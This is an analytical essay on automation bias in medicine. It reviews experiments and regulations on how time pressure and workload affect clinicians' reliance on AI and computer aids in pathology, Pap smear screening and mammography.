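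Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's figure of 60%, and settles on 55%. The estimate has moved 15 points and is still five points from the AI's, so reliance is 15 ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.75. Here the ordinary weight of advice is also 0.75. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that reliance in the negative consultations rose from 0.58 to 0.65.

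This version ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist moves from 40% down to 30%, away from the AI's 60%, the ordinary measure gives −0.5, but this version gives 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, which looks like partial agreement. Any inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart therefore counts as reliance. Hurried people are probably less consistent, so the score could rise under time pressure even if they gave the AI no extra weight.

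Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much each pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate contributed to the final one. Under the time limit, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the pathologist's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis takes direction into account, but a hurried first estimate is a less exact record of the pathologist's usual judgment, which could also lower its weight. Together, the two results make it likely that time pressure increased the AI's influence, though perhaps by less than measured.

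More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them when it is wrong and costs them accuracy when it is right.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results may disagree partly because the studies put people under different amounts of time pressure. The number of seconds allowed is a poor measure of that pressure, which depends on how long people would choose to take. In the 2021 baggage experiment, participants with ten seconds took about 6.5 seconds to clear a bag correctly and about three to find a weapon. A five-second limit cut the time for clearing a typical bag by about a quarter but left enough time to find a typical weapon. People could make up most of the lost time by moving faster and searching less. A much shorter limit might leave them with little information except the aid's advice.

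An experiment with programmers cut the time much more sharply and did find an effect. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The score estimates the share of steps the AI saved, so work that would take 20 steps alone and took 11 with AI scores 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451 and those with four averaged 0.308. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much AI-written code they kept or how mentally demanding they found the work. Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to validate their score and assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so it is weaker evidence for that assumption than it looks. The score also doesn't measure whether developers missed more of the AI's mistakes when they handed over more work.

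The aid's reliability probably explains whether time pressure helps better than it explains whether people rely on the aid. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, participants used an aid least efficiently when it was most reliable and when their task was hardest. People in those conditions have the most to gain if a deadline pushes them to follow good advice. People had little to gain from following the 2021 baggage aid, because they performed better than it did when they weren't hurried. But the human and machine together can score higher overall even if the catch rate falls.

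Aids also differ in whether using them saves time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to sort shapes as quickly as possible. An aid that was right half the time made them slower than working alone, and one that was right 82% of the time did not make them significantly faster. Reading the advice and weighing it against the shape took time. A person in a hurry might sensibly ignore such an aid. By contrast, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions with a tool that could do part of the planning, and the participants used it significantly more often under time pressure.

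The time needed to use the AI's output might also explain the mixed findings on workload. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, concludes that people usually depend on automation more as tasks get harder, but cites studies that found the opposite. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that some overloaded users follow the AI to avoid mental effort, while others stop using it because it complicates the task. They add that researchers don't yet understand why users respond differently. If the time needed is the reason, the same deadline should make people accept a one-word verdict more often and read a page of explanation less often. None of these experiments varied both the deadline and the time needed to use the AI's output.

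In most review jobs, accepting the machine's output is the quickest thing a checker can do, so these jobs are more like the cases in which people relied on the aid. They also lack a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues note that deadlines in pathology come from the number of specimens, and a radiologist told to read faster has no timer on each scan either. A pathologist who agrees with the AI four seconds into a ten-second countdown can't use the other six on the next patch, but with a daily caseload she can use the time she saves on other work, which gives her a reason to agree quickly that the countdown did not.

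## Pap smears: a legal cap on machine-assisted checks

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a laboratory examines for cancer and changes that can lead to it. A cytotechnologist, or screener, looks at each slide through a microscope, signs off on the normal ones and sends the suspicious ones to a pathologist. US law limits the number of slides in a screener's daily caseload, and in 2003 regulators doubled the limit for slides that a machine had scanned first.

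*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes the ThinPrep Imaging System, a machine that scans each slide and picks 22 small areas (fields of view) using features such as the size and staining of the cells' nuclei. The microscope then moves to each field for the screener to examine. If she sees nothing abnormal, she may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If she sees something abnormal in even one field, she has to examine the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review. A rival system, FocalPoint, works in much the same way but picks ten fields.

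Neither machine gives a diagnosis, so the screener can't follow a wrong one. But the machine can pick 22 fields that don't include the abnormal cells, and if she then reports the slide as negative, she makes an omission error. She can also overlook abnormal cells in a field the machine did show her, which is an ordinary mistake rather than automation bias because the machine had selected the right field. Time pressure could make both kinds of error more common.

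### How 100 slides became 200

In November 1987, a front-page *Wall Street Journal* article reported that Pap tests were missing much cervical cancer because of laboratory errors (Birdsong, 2012). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. Under the resulting rules, a screener may examine at most 100 slides by hand in a day and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016) explained for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the machines, that the 100-slide limit came from expert opinion. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every screener based on her performance.

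The FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day and FocalPoint in 2008 with a limit of 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Both limits came from the manufacturers' approval trials. Faison (2012) explained the method to the same advisory committee. Analysts calculated each screener's hourly slide rate, discarded the data if her accuracy had fallen, took a rate near the top of those remaining, and multiplied it by eight to get the daily limit.

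Few of the screeners had worked close to eight hours. Tarik Elsheikh, the pathologist who led the 2010 study, later chaired an American Society of Cytopathology task force on the subject, and his *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* gives the hours behind the trial results. The fastest ThinPrep screener had a rate of 230 slides a day but averaged only 4.2 hours of screening, or about 120 slides. At a site where screeners averaged 7.8 hours, the rate was 109. No FocalPoint screener worked more than five hours a day.

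Faison considered the multiplication acceptable for setting an upper limit, but not a screener's daily workload. A limit has to be higher than normal working speeds, but multiplying by eight assumes that people are as quick and accurate in their eighth hour as in their fourth, and it ignores breaks. The trials also left out most of the time screeners spend checking patients' details and entering results.

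Laboratories then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of examination. In 2010 the FDA told them all to use the same rule, which Gutierrez converts into minutes.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Minutes implied |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| The whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| The fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

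The cap is 100 counted slides, so a screener can reach 200 real ones only if none of them needs a full review. In general:

slides allowed per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + share of slides needing full review)

If one slide in five needs a full review, she may screen 142.

Finding something therefore uses three times as much of the cap as finding nothing. That seems fair, since a full review takes longer, and a laboratory that measured a screener's work in counted slides would give her credit for the extra time. But if it measures her work in patients, each full review leaves room under the cap for two fewer patients. A screener with a target to meet then has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal.

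### Two seconds per field

Elsheikh calculated how much time the 200-slide limit leaves for examining each slide. Eight hours divided by 200 slides gives 144 seconds per slide. Placing and aligning the slide takes 48 of those seconds, and the computer records take another 43. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields of view, or 2.4 seconds each.

| Slides in eight hours | Seconds per slide | Seconds left for the fields | Seconds per field |
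|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 53 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 192 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 288 | 197 | 9.0 |

The overheads for each slide take the same time at every speed, so the time for looking shrinks faster than the total time per slide. Doubling the number of slides from 100 to 200 halves the total time for each but cuts the time per field by almost three-quarters. These figures assume no breaks. If a screener doing 200 slides took an hour of breaks in the eight hours, as the task force recommends, they would have 35 seconds per slide to look at the fields, or 1.6 seconds per field. By comparison, the unhurried condition in the blood-cell experiment by Trueblood and colleagues allowed five seconds for a single cell.

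If someone else does the record-keeping, 200 slides a day leave 4.3 seconds per field. An experienced screener can presumably dismiss most normal fields at a glance. The arithmetic shows that 200 slides a day is a very tight limit, but we need an experiment to know at what speed screeners start to miss things.

Few laboratories seem to work close to 200 slides per screener per day. Elsheikh cites a survey of 31 laboratories in which every hospital laboratory averaged 100 or fewer, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. But the survey covered only about 5% of US screeners, and the large commercial laboratories, which probably have the most to gain from speed, hardly took part.

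### Asking screeners to go faster

Elsheikh and colleagues ran their experiment in an Indianapolis laboratory that used the ThinPrep imager. Three screeners, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, gave up all other duties for eight weeks and screened 9,667 slides. For the first three weeks they worked at their usual speed. For the next three, the researchers encouraged them to go as fast as they felt they safely could. For the last two, each had a personal target about 15% above her average in the middle phase. The researchers described the target as an expectation and said there was no mandatory minimum. The table shows slides per day and the share that each screener reported as abnormal.

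| Screener | Usual speed | As fast as felt safe | With a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2.5 years) | 79 slides, 10.4% | 87 slides, 12.1% | 110 slides, 9.8% |
| 2 (7.5 years) | 87 slides, 9.0% | 100 slides, 8.0% | 118 slides, 7.8% |
| 3 (18.5 years) | 98 slides, 11.7% | 121 slides, 8.2% | 128 slides, 8.5% |

Between the first phase and the last, the average workload rose from about 87 slides a day to 118, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The screeners did a full manual review of 20.1% of slides, down from 25.2%, and reported abnormal cells on 8.3% of all slides, down from 10.4%.

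Elsheikh and colleagues report that this fall in abnormal findings was highly significant (p < 0.001), but their counts for the last phase are inconsistent. The screeners' individual totals add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%), while the combined results list 300 (9.7%), and neither matches the published 8.3%. A rough recalculation with 267 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the fall is probably real, but with 300 it could easily be chance.

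The screeners saw different slides at each speed, so the fall in findings could also mean that the last batch happened to contain fewer abnormal slides. To check, other screeners in the laboratory re-examined every slide. The share of abnormal slides that the three had missed (the false-negative fraction) rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, or from 11 slides to 21. This increase is consistent with the fall in findings but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

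The true number of misses was probably higher. The researchers cite an estimate that rescreening catches only about 30% of them, and Gill (2012) warns that a low false-negative figure can be dangerously misleading because it would be accurate only if rescreening caught every miss. Elsheikh and colleagues tripled their counts to allow for this, and the p-value dropped below 0.01. Tripling is a reasonable way to estimate how many slides the screeners missed, but it can't strengthen the evidence for a difference, because nobody observed the extra misses.

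Another check used the human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancers. Most of the lost findings belonged to the mildest category, cells that look odd without clearly being precancerous. Slides in this category fell from 6.7% of all slides to 4.9%, and the share of them with high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh and his task force took this as a sign that the screeners had become more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, which seems right. The same percentages imply that odd-looking slides with high-risk HPV fell only from about 3.2% of all slides to 2.9%, while those without it fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. Most of the findings that the hurried screeners stopped reporting were therefore those where a miss is least likely to harm the patient. Findings of high-grade precancer, which matter much more, fell from 0.9% of slides to 0.7%, but there were too few cases for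 this difference to be statistically significant.

Screener 3 accounts for roughly 70% of the missing findings. She was the fastest at the start and also found the most, so speed alone did not make her a poor screener. Her findings dropped from 11.7% to 8.2% in the middle phase, when she was supposed to go only as fast as felt safe. If that drop was real, she could not tell when she was working too fast. Screener 1 sped up by about 10% in the same phase and found slightly more than before.

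Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment over six weeks, using FocalPoint and three different screeners. Elsheikh, a co-author, reports larger effects there. The screeners went from about 77 to 114 slides a day, cut the time they spent on each slide's fields from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes, and reduced the share of slides that got a full manual review from 38% to 19%. They reported abnormal cells on 10.5% of slides, down from 15.5% (p < 0.001). The false-negative fraction rose, but it's unclear by how much because Elsheikh's figures for it are inconsistent.

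Having two experiments, with different machines in different laboratories, strengthens the evidence, but they involved only six screeners in total, for six to eight weeks. The slow phase always came first, so any fatigue or boredom that built up over the weeks would look like an effect of speed. The screeners might also have adapted with more practice or feedback. Elsheikh argues that no published study shows screeners adapting at these speeds, but hardly anyone had studied the question, and a laboratory can seldom spare three people for two months to do so.

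### How an expectation became a quota

Elsheikh and colleagues interviewed the three Indianapolis screeners four days after the experiment ended. The screeners had been comfortable in the first phase. In the other two phases, they all set themselves quotas, although nobody had required it, and two used a timer to keep pace. They said they had come to see their main task as getting through as many slides as possible and had thought less about the patients, which made them feel guilty. They stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes a screener noticed yeast and could not remember whether she had seen it on the current slide or two slides earlier.

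The Indianapolis screeners' experience is a reason not to rely on the suggestion from Skitka's flight simulations that demanding speed might do little harm if accuracy counted too. The screeners were told that quality must not suffer, and they knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, yet the speed target seems to have overridden everything else. Each screener could track progress towards the target during the day but got little feedback on what they were missing. Elsheikh and colleagues also suspect that the rechecking made the screeners less careful, since someone else would catch their mistakes.

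In the last phase, the screeners often ran out of slides before their eight-hour shift ended. Their average screening time fell from 7.3 hours a day to 6.7, so they could have spent longer looking at the slides. In that sense, the pressure came from the target and the pace it set, and little of it from the length of the shift.

### Whether the machine made hurrying worse

According to the interviews, screeners working at their normal speed took a quick look beyond the edges of the 22 fields. When hurrying, they looked only at the fields the machine had picked, and they ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. Both changes left more of the search to the machine and would make omission errors more likely on slides where it had picked the wrong fields. Elsheikh and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues showing that the most abnormal cells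 are not always in the 22 fields.

However, most misses with the imager seem to happen when the screener overlooks abnormal cells in a field they viewed. In a study by Roberts and colleagues, cited by Elsheikh and colleagues, most missed slides had abnormal changes in at least one of the fields that the screener looked at. If the same was true in Indianapolis, most of the extra misses came from looking too briefly at fields that contained abnormal cells. Neither speed-up experiment recorded where the missed cells were, so nobody can say how many of the errors were due to automation bias.

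Neither experiment tested screeners working faster without a machine. The research on hurried screeners that Trueblood and colleagues cite suggests that they would lose some accuracy with or without an imager. The nearest thing to a comparison is a 2010 analysis by Renshaw, a task force member, which Elsheikh summarises. At 60 to 103 slides a day, screeners using the imager consistently found more high-grade precancer than screeners working by hand, but above 103 they did not. On this evidence, the imager can help a laboratory find more disease, but much of that benefit disappears when the laboratory uses it to screen more slides.

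### An average of 70

In 2011 the task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 counted slides a day with these machines. If one slide in five needs a full review, that equals 100 actual slides. The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of Pap screening a day, with compulsory breaks away from the microscope.

Neither speed-up experiment came near the legal cap. Applying the FDA's rule to the published averages gives roughly these counts:

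| Experiment | Normal speed, counted slides | Fastest phase, counted slides |
|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, Indianapolis | 66 | 83 |
| FocalPoint | 67 | 79 |

A laboratory could have worked at the speeds where findings fell and still been well within the law. An average of 70 would have ruled out those speeds while allowing the normal ones. The experiments are not independent support for 70, because the task force relied on them and three of its six members had worked on at least one. But the cap of 100 was based only on expert opinion and a multiplication by eight, not on any experiment.

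The task force also said that at least 15% of slides should get a full manual review, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher. Without this minimum, a laboratory could fit more slides under the cap by reviewing fewer of them in full. Elsheikh and colleagues mention an Irish study in which screeners fully reviewed only 3% of slides. At that rate, the FDA's rule would allow 188 slides a day, compared with 153 at 15%.

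In 2010 the FDA warned laboratories not to treat the legal maximum as a target or as the output they expect from a screener each day. A workload cap can become a review quota, because a manager who knows that the law permits 100 might well ask why a screener does only 70. The FDA also complained that supervisors weren't setting the personal limits that the law requires.

In 2016 Gutierrez proposed a personal limit for each screener. The machine would calculate her count from her own recent working times, perhaps over the previous two to four weeks, starting from the typical times of 102 screeners in a government study. Faster screeners would then have higher maximums than slower ones, which would suit people who are fast and accurate. But if the count depended only on time, a screener who began to rush would be allowed to do more slides, unless her supervisor also checked how many she missed.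 Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would limit the problem.

### An AI that makes each check shorter

Hologic sells a newer machine, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which uses a neural network to pick out suspicious cells. The screener looks at 30 pictures on a monitor, in five rows of six, instead of moving a glass slide under a microscope. She can call up six more pictures for each row or look at the rest of the slide.

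Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, studied 512,177 Pap tests from a Dallas laboratory that replaced the older imager with Genius in August 2024. The average screener's daily caseload rose 27%, from 74.5 to 94.7, and the share of tests the laboratory reported as abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%. In Indianapolis, a somewhat larger increase in speed had coincided with fewer findings.

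The two results are compatible because the Dallas screeners had a shorter task, whereas the speed-up experiments kept the same machine and changed only the pace. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, timed two screeners from the same laboratory on 1,500 cases. The screeners averaged 133.2 seconds per case with the older imager and 64.8 with Genius. If those times applied to everyone, 74.5 cases on the older imager would take about 2 hours 45 minutes and 94.7 cases on Genius about 1 hour 40 minutes, so screeners would be handling more cases under less time pressure.

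Weatherhead and colleagues did not measure how many abnormal slides the screeners missed, and more findings don't necessarily mean fewer misses. Most of the increase was in the mildest category, and they had no biopsies to show how much of it was real disease. A study by Murphy and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Its reviewers called 10.0% of cases abnormal with Genius and 6.3% with the older imager, while the laboratory had originally diagnosed only 5.8% as abnormal. Reviewers recognised more of the 87 originally abnormal cases with Genius than with the older imager, 74 against 66, but that difference could be due to chance.

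The gain in speed is also hard to attribute entirely to the AI. Weatherhead and colleagues followed eight screeners individually. Four were new to the job and went from 45–68 cases a day to 87–122, but they would probably have become faster with experience. The four senior screeners, who also had other duties, gained only about 5 to 17 cases a day. One of the study's authors works for Hologic, as do two of the 2025 study's authors.

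The trial in FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* provides better evidence about misses. An expert panel had settled the correct diagnosis for each slide. Reviewers called 8.3% of the abnormal slides normal with Genius and 9.9% by hand. For high-grade precancer and cancer together, they gave a correct high-grade result 81.5% of the time with Genius and 77.9% with the older imager, though with slightly more false alarms. Practice might explain part of the improvement, because the reviewers always read the slides by hand first, then with the older imager, and last with Genius, with at least two weeks between readings, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024).

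A trial in China avoided that problem by alternating sessions with and without AI. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that four non-expert readers detected 85.7% of abnormal slides with a deep-learning system and 71.3% without it, and read much faster with it. So there is fairly good evidence that modern AI can help people find more abnormalities in less time. But readers were not asked to hurry in either trial.

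The FDA applies the same workload rule to Genius. A case counts as half a slide if the screener uses only the digital images and as one and a half if she also examines the glass slide, and the cap is again 100 slides. She may therefore read up to 200 cases in a day of at least eight hours if she uses only the images, but a case that she doubts enough to check on glass still counts three times as much toward the cap.

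To justify the rule, the FDA looked at whether faster screeners in the trial were less accurate. The 12 screeners' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and their speed had almost no relationship with the share of abnormal slides they detected. But this compares different people, each working at her own chosen pace. The same comparison would not have revealed the problem in Indianapolis, where the fastest screener at normal speed also reported the most abnormal slides, and the drop came only when she worked faster than usual. It was also unusually easy to stay alert in the trial, because between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, compared with about one in 20 in routine work. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

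At 200 cases in eight hours, a screener has 144 seconds for each case. If the records still take 43 seconds, 101 seconds remain for the 30 pictures, or about 3.4 seconds each. Hologic's instructions require her to look at every picture because the software does not rank them. The 3.4 seconds is more than the 2.4 seconds per field on the older machine, and considerably more than the screeners in the 2025 study used. But the trial timed individual cases, read by people who were fitting it around other work, and the busiest of the eight screeners in Dallas averaged 122.5 cases a day. As in 2003, the FDA set a limit of 200 without evidence from anyone who had kept up that pace for a full day.

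## Mammograms and other scans read with computer marks

Neither Pap smear experiment could separate automation bias from ordinary haste. Breast screening studies can measure the bias more directly because many radiologists have read the same X-rays with and without software.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan. The radiologist examines the scan, considers the marks and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. On a mammogram (a breast X-ray), an unmarked cancer can lead to an omission error, and a false mark can lead to a commission error.

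The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD for under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

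### Cancers the software left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when CAD misses a cancer. Twenty British film readers, mostly radiologists and radiographers, examined the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had marked only harmless spots in 11 of those cases and nothing in the other nine.

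The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers then showed the same mammograms, without the software's marks, to 19 other readers with similar experience, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 where CAD marked only other spots | 53% | 66% |
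| 9 where CAD marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women even when the marks were right, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could account for part of the other differences between the groups. The gap was much larger for unmarked cancers (25 percentage points) than for correctly marked ones (nine), which is the pattern automation bias would produce. It also remained after the researchers set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays.

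The readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. They had all used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included six to 11 healthy women with unmarked images, but only one or two women with cancer whose images were unmarked. In the new set, nine of the 27 women with unmarked images had cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the software would miss so many. Some of these omission errors therefore look like sensible inferences from past experience, even though they were wrong.

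Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead a reader in two ways. She might stop searching too soon, or notice something doubtful and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. The experiment could not show which happened more often. The distinction matters for workload because more time would help a reader who stops too soon, but might do little for one who has seen the cancer and dismissed it.

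### Stronger and weaker readers

The earlier trial had a better design for measuring CAD's effect. Fifty readers each examined the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. They read each woman's mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order. In the trial, CAD had no significant effect on the average reader.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether the average hid opposite effects. They scored each reader's skill without CAD:

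discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

They also scored the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised the recall rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered the recall rate on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points. Both effects were statistically significant.

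The loss was much larger per reading, but the gain applied to far more readings. The 44 weaker readers made about 1,980 decisions on the easier cancers, so their gain of 1.6 percentage points is roughly 32 more correct recalls. The six stronger readers made about 90 decisions on the harder cancers, so their loss of 14.5 points is roughly 13 fewer correct recalls.

Thirteen decisions by six people is weak evidence, and Povyakalo and colleagues set the cutoff between stronger and weaker readers after seeing where the effect changed. They also identified the strongest readers by their scores without CAD, and some of those readers were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse in another one anyway. The researchers discount this problem because skill, as they measured it, was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader recalled. But the correlation came close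 to significance (p = 0.08), so luck could still explain part of the loss.

A firmer result is that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but this software tended to miss the same cancers as people did.

### Screening with and without CAD in American clinics

Experiments like these contain far more cancers than a normal day's work, so they can't show how often CAD misleads radiologists in practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002, during which time seven of the facilities adopted CAD. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists called back 32% more women for tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear improvement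 in early detection. According to NEJM Clinician, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%.

The extra recalls suggest that radiologists were making commission errors. CAD also added to their workload, because they had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer it marked. They could probably dismiss most of the false marks quickly.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. The extra recalls had disappeared by then, but the software still did not help.

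| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, as a share of all cancers | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly passed | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Radiologists may have learned to ignore most marks, or newer software and digital images may have made false marks less of a problem. Neither would explain another of the study's findings. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. This would be expected if they were overlooking cancers that CAD had not marked. But these radiologists typically used CAD for more than nine in ten mammograms, so their results without it rest on relatively few cancers, and the clinics without CAD may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

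These comparisons make it unlikely that CAD of that period helped much, but they are weaker evidence that it caused omission errors, because a radiologist who ignored the software completely would also have detected no more cancers with it than without it.

### Wrong AI ratings and experience

A more recent experiment used advice that was harder to ignore. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, although the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

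| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't translate directly into missed cancers, because some neighbouring ratings lead to the same care. For example, a woman doesn't need a biopsy for a harmless finding, whether or not the radiologist records it.

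*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger effect of reader experience when brain scans carried false AI marks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false mark as clean in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers rated them as clean in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

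Experience may protect against false marks better than against missing ones. An expert can look at a falsely marked spot and recognise a harmless bend in a blood vessel, but when a mark is missing, she has no particular spot to check. This would help reconcile the aneurysm results with those of Povyakalo and colleagues, whose strongest readers did worse with CAD on cancers that the software had mostly missed. However, the studies are small, and the most skilled readers are not necessarily the most experienced.

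A reader may change her mind after seeing AI output because the software drew her attention to something she had overlooked, or because she deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded trainee radiologists' reasons for such changes. They gave both reasons about equally often when they changed a rating, but when they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

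*The message matters* describes earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when computer-aided detection (CAD) failed to mark them than when they had no CAD. Showing the marks later may reduce this problem. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the marks immediately with showing them only after people had searched the image. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms.

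The British readers in the 2004 experiment were also told to look at the films before the marks, but they had the marked printout in front of them throughout. An instruction like this is easy to skip, especially when a reader is in a hurry. Software that hides the marks until the reader has searched the films would be harder to get around, although the reader could still rush that search.

### Reading at double speed

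These experiments are good evidence of automation bias in radiology, but they don't show whether a heavier workload makes it worse. Alberdi, Povyakalo and their colleagues compared readings with and without CAD, while Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the advice was right. Fenton's and Lehman's teams compared mammograms read with and without CAD in ordinary practice. None of the five studies varied the number of scans or the time allowed for each.

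Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) varied reading speed, but without AI. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. They made major misses on six of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

This is a large effect from a very small experiment. The statistical test treated the 120 readings as independent, although only five people made them. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya said that confirming the result would take a larger study with a mix of cases closer to an average workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a similar criticism by the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who think it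 risky to generalise to all radiology practices from a few radiologists reading a few scans.

Edwards and colleagues had 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and false alarms became less common when they had less time. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept it up.

High volume could also affect accuracy by making sessions longer, even without a deadline. In a reanalysis of six radiology studies, readers spent between 9% and 23% less time per case as a session went on. In three of the longer sessions, with 60 to 100 scans, they either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. The same change did not appear in mammography sessions of 27 or 50 cases. A high daily quota would combine less time per scan with a longer run of scans. Comparing errors on busy and quiet days alone can't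 separate these two effects, and busy days may also bring more difficult patients.

The hurried Pap smear screeners in Indianapolis also became more reluctant to report abnormalities. If radiologists with CAD react similarly, a heavier workload should increase omission errors, because passing an unmarked scan is quickest. It might reduce commission errors, because recalling a woman for a false mark takes more work than dismissing the mark. This prediction comes from separate experiments. To test it, researchers would have to give radiologists wrong AI output at more than one reading speed, much as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists, using a ten-second countdown.

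### Trials in which AI reduced the number of readings

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, while programmes are short of radiologists. Newer AI systems mark suspicious spots and also give each mammogram a risk score, which a programme can use to decide how many people should look at it.

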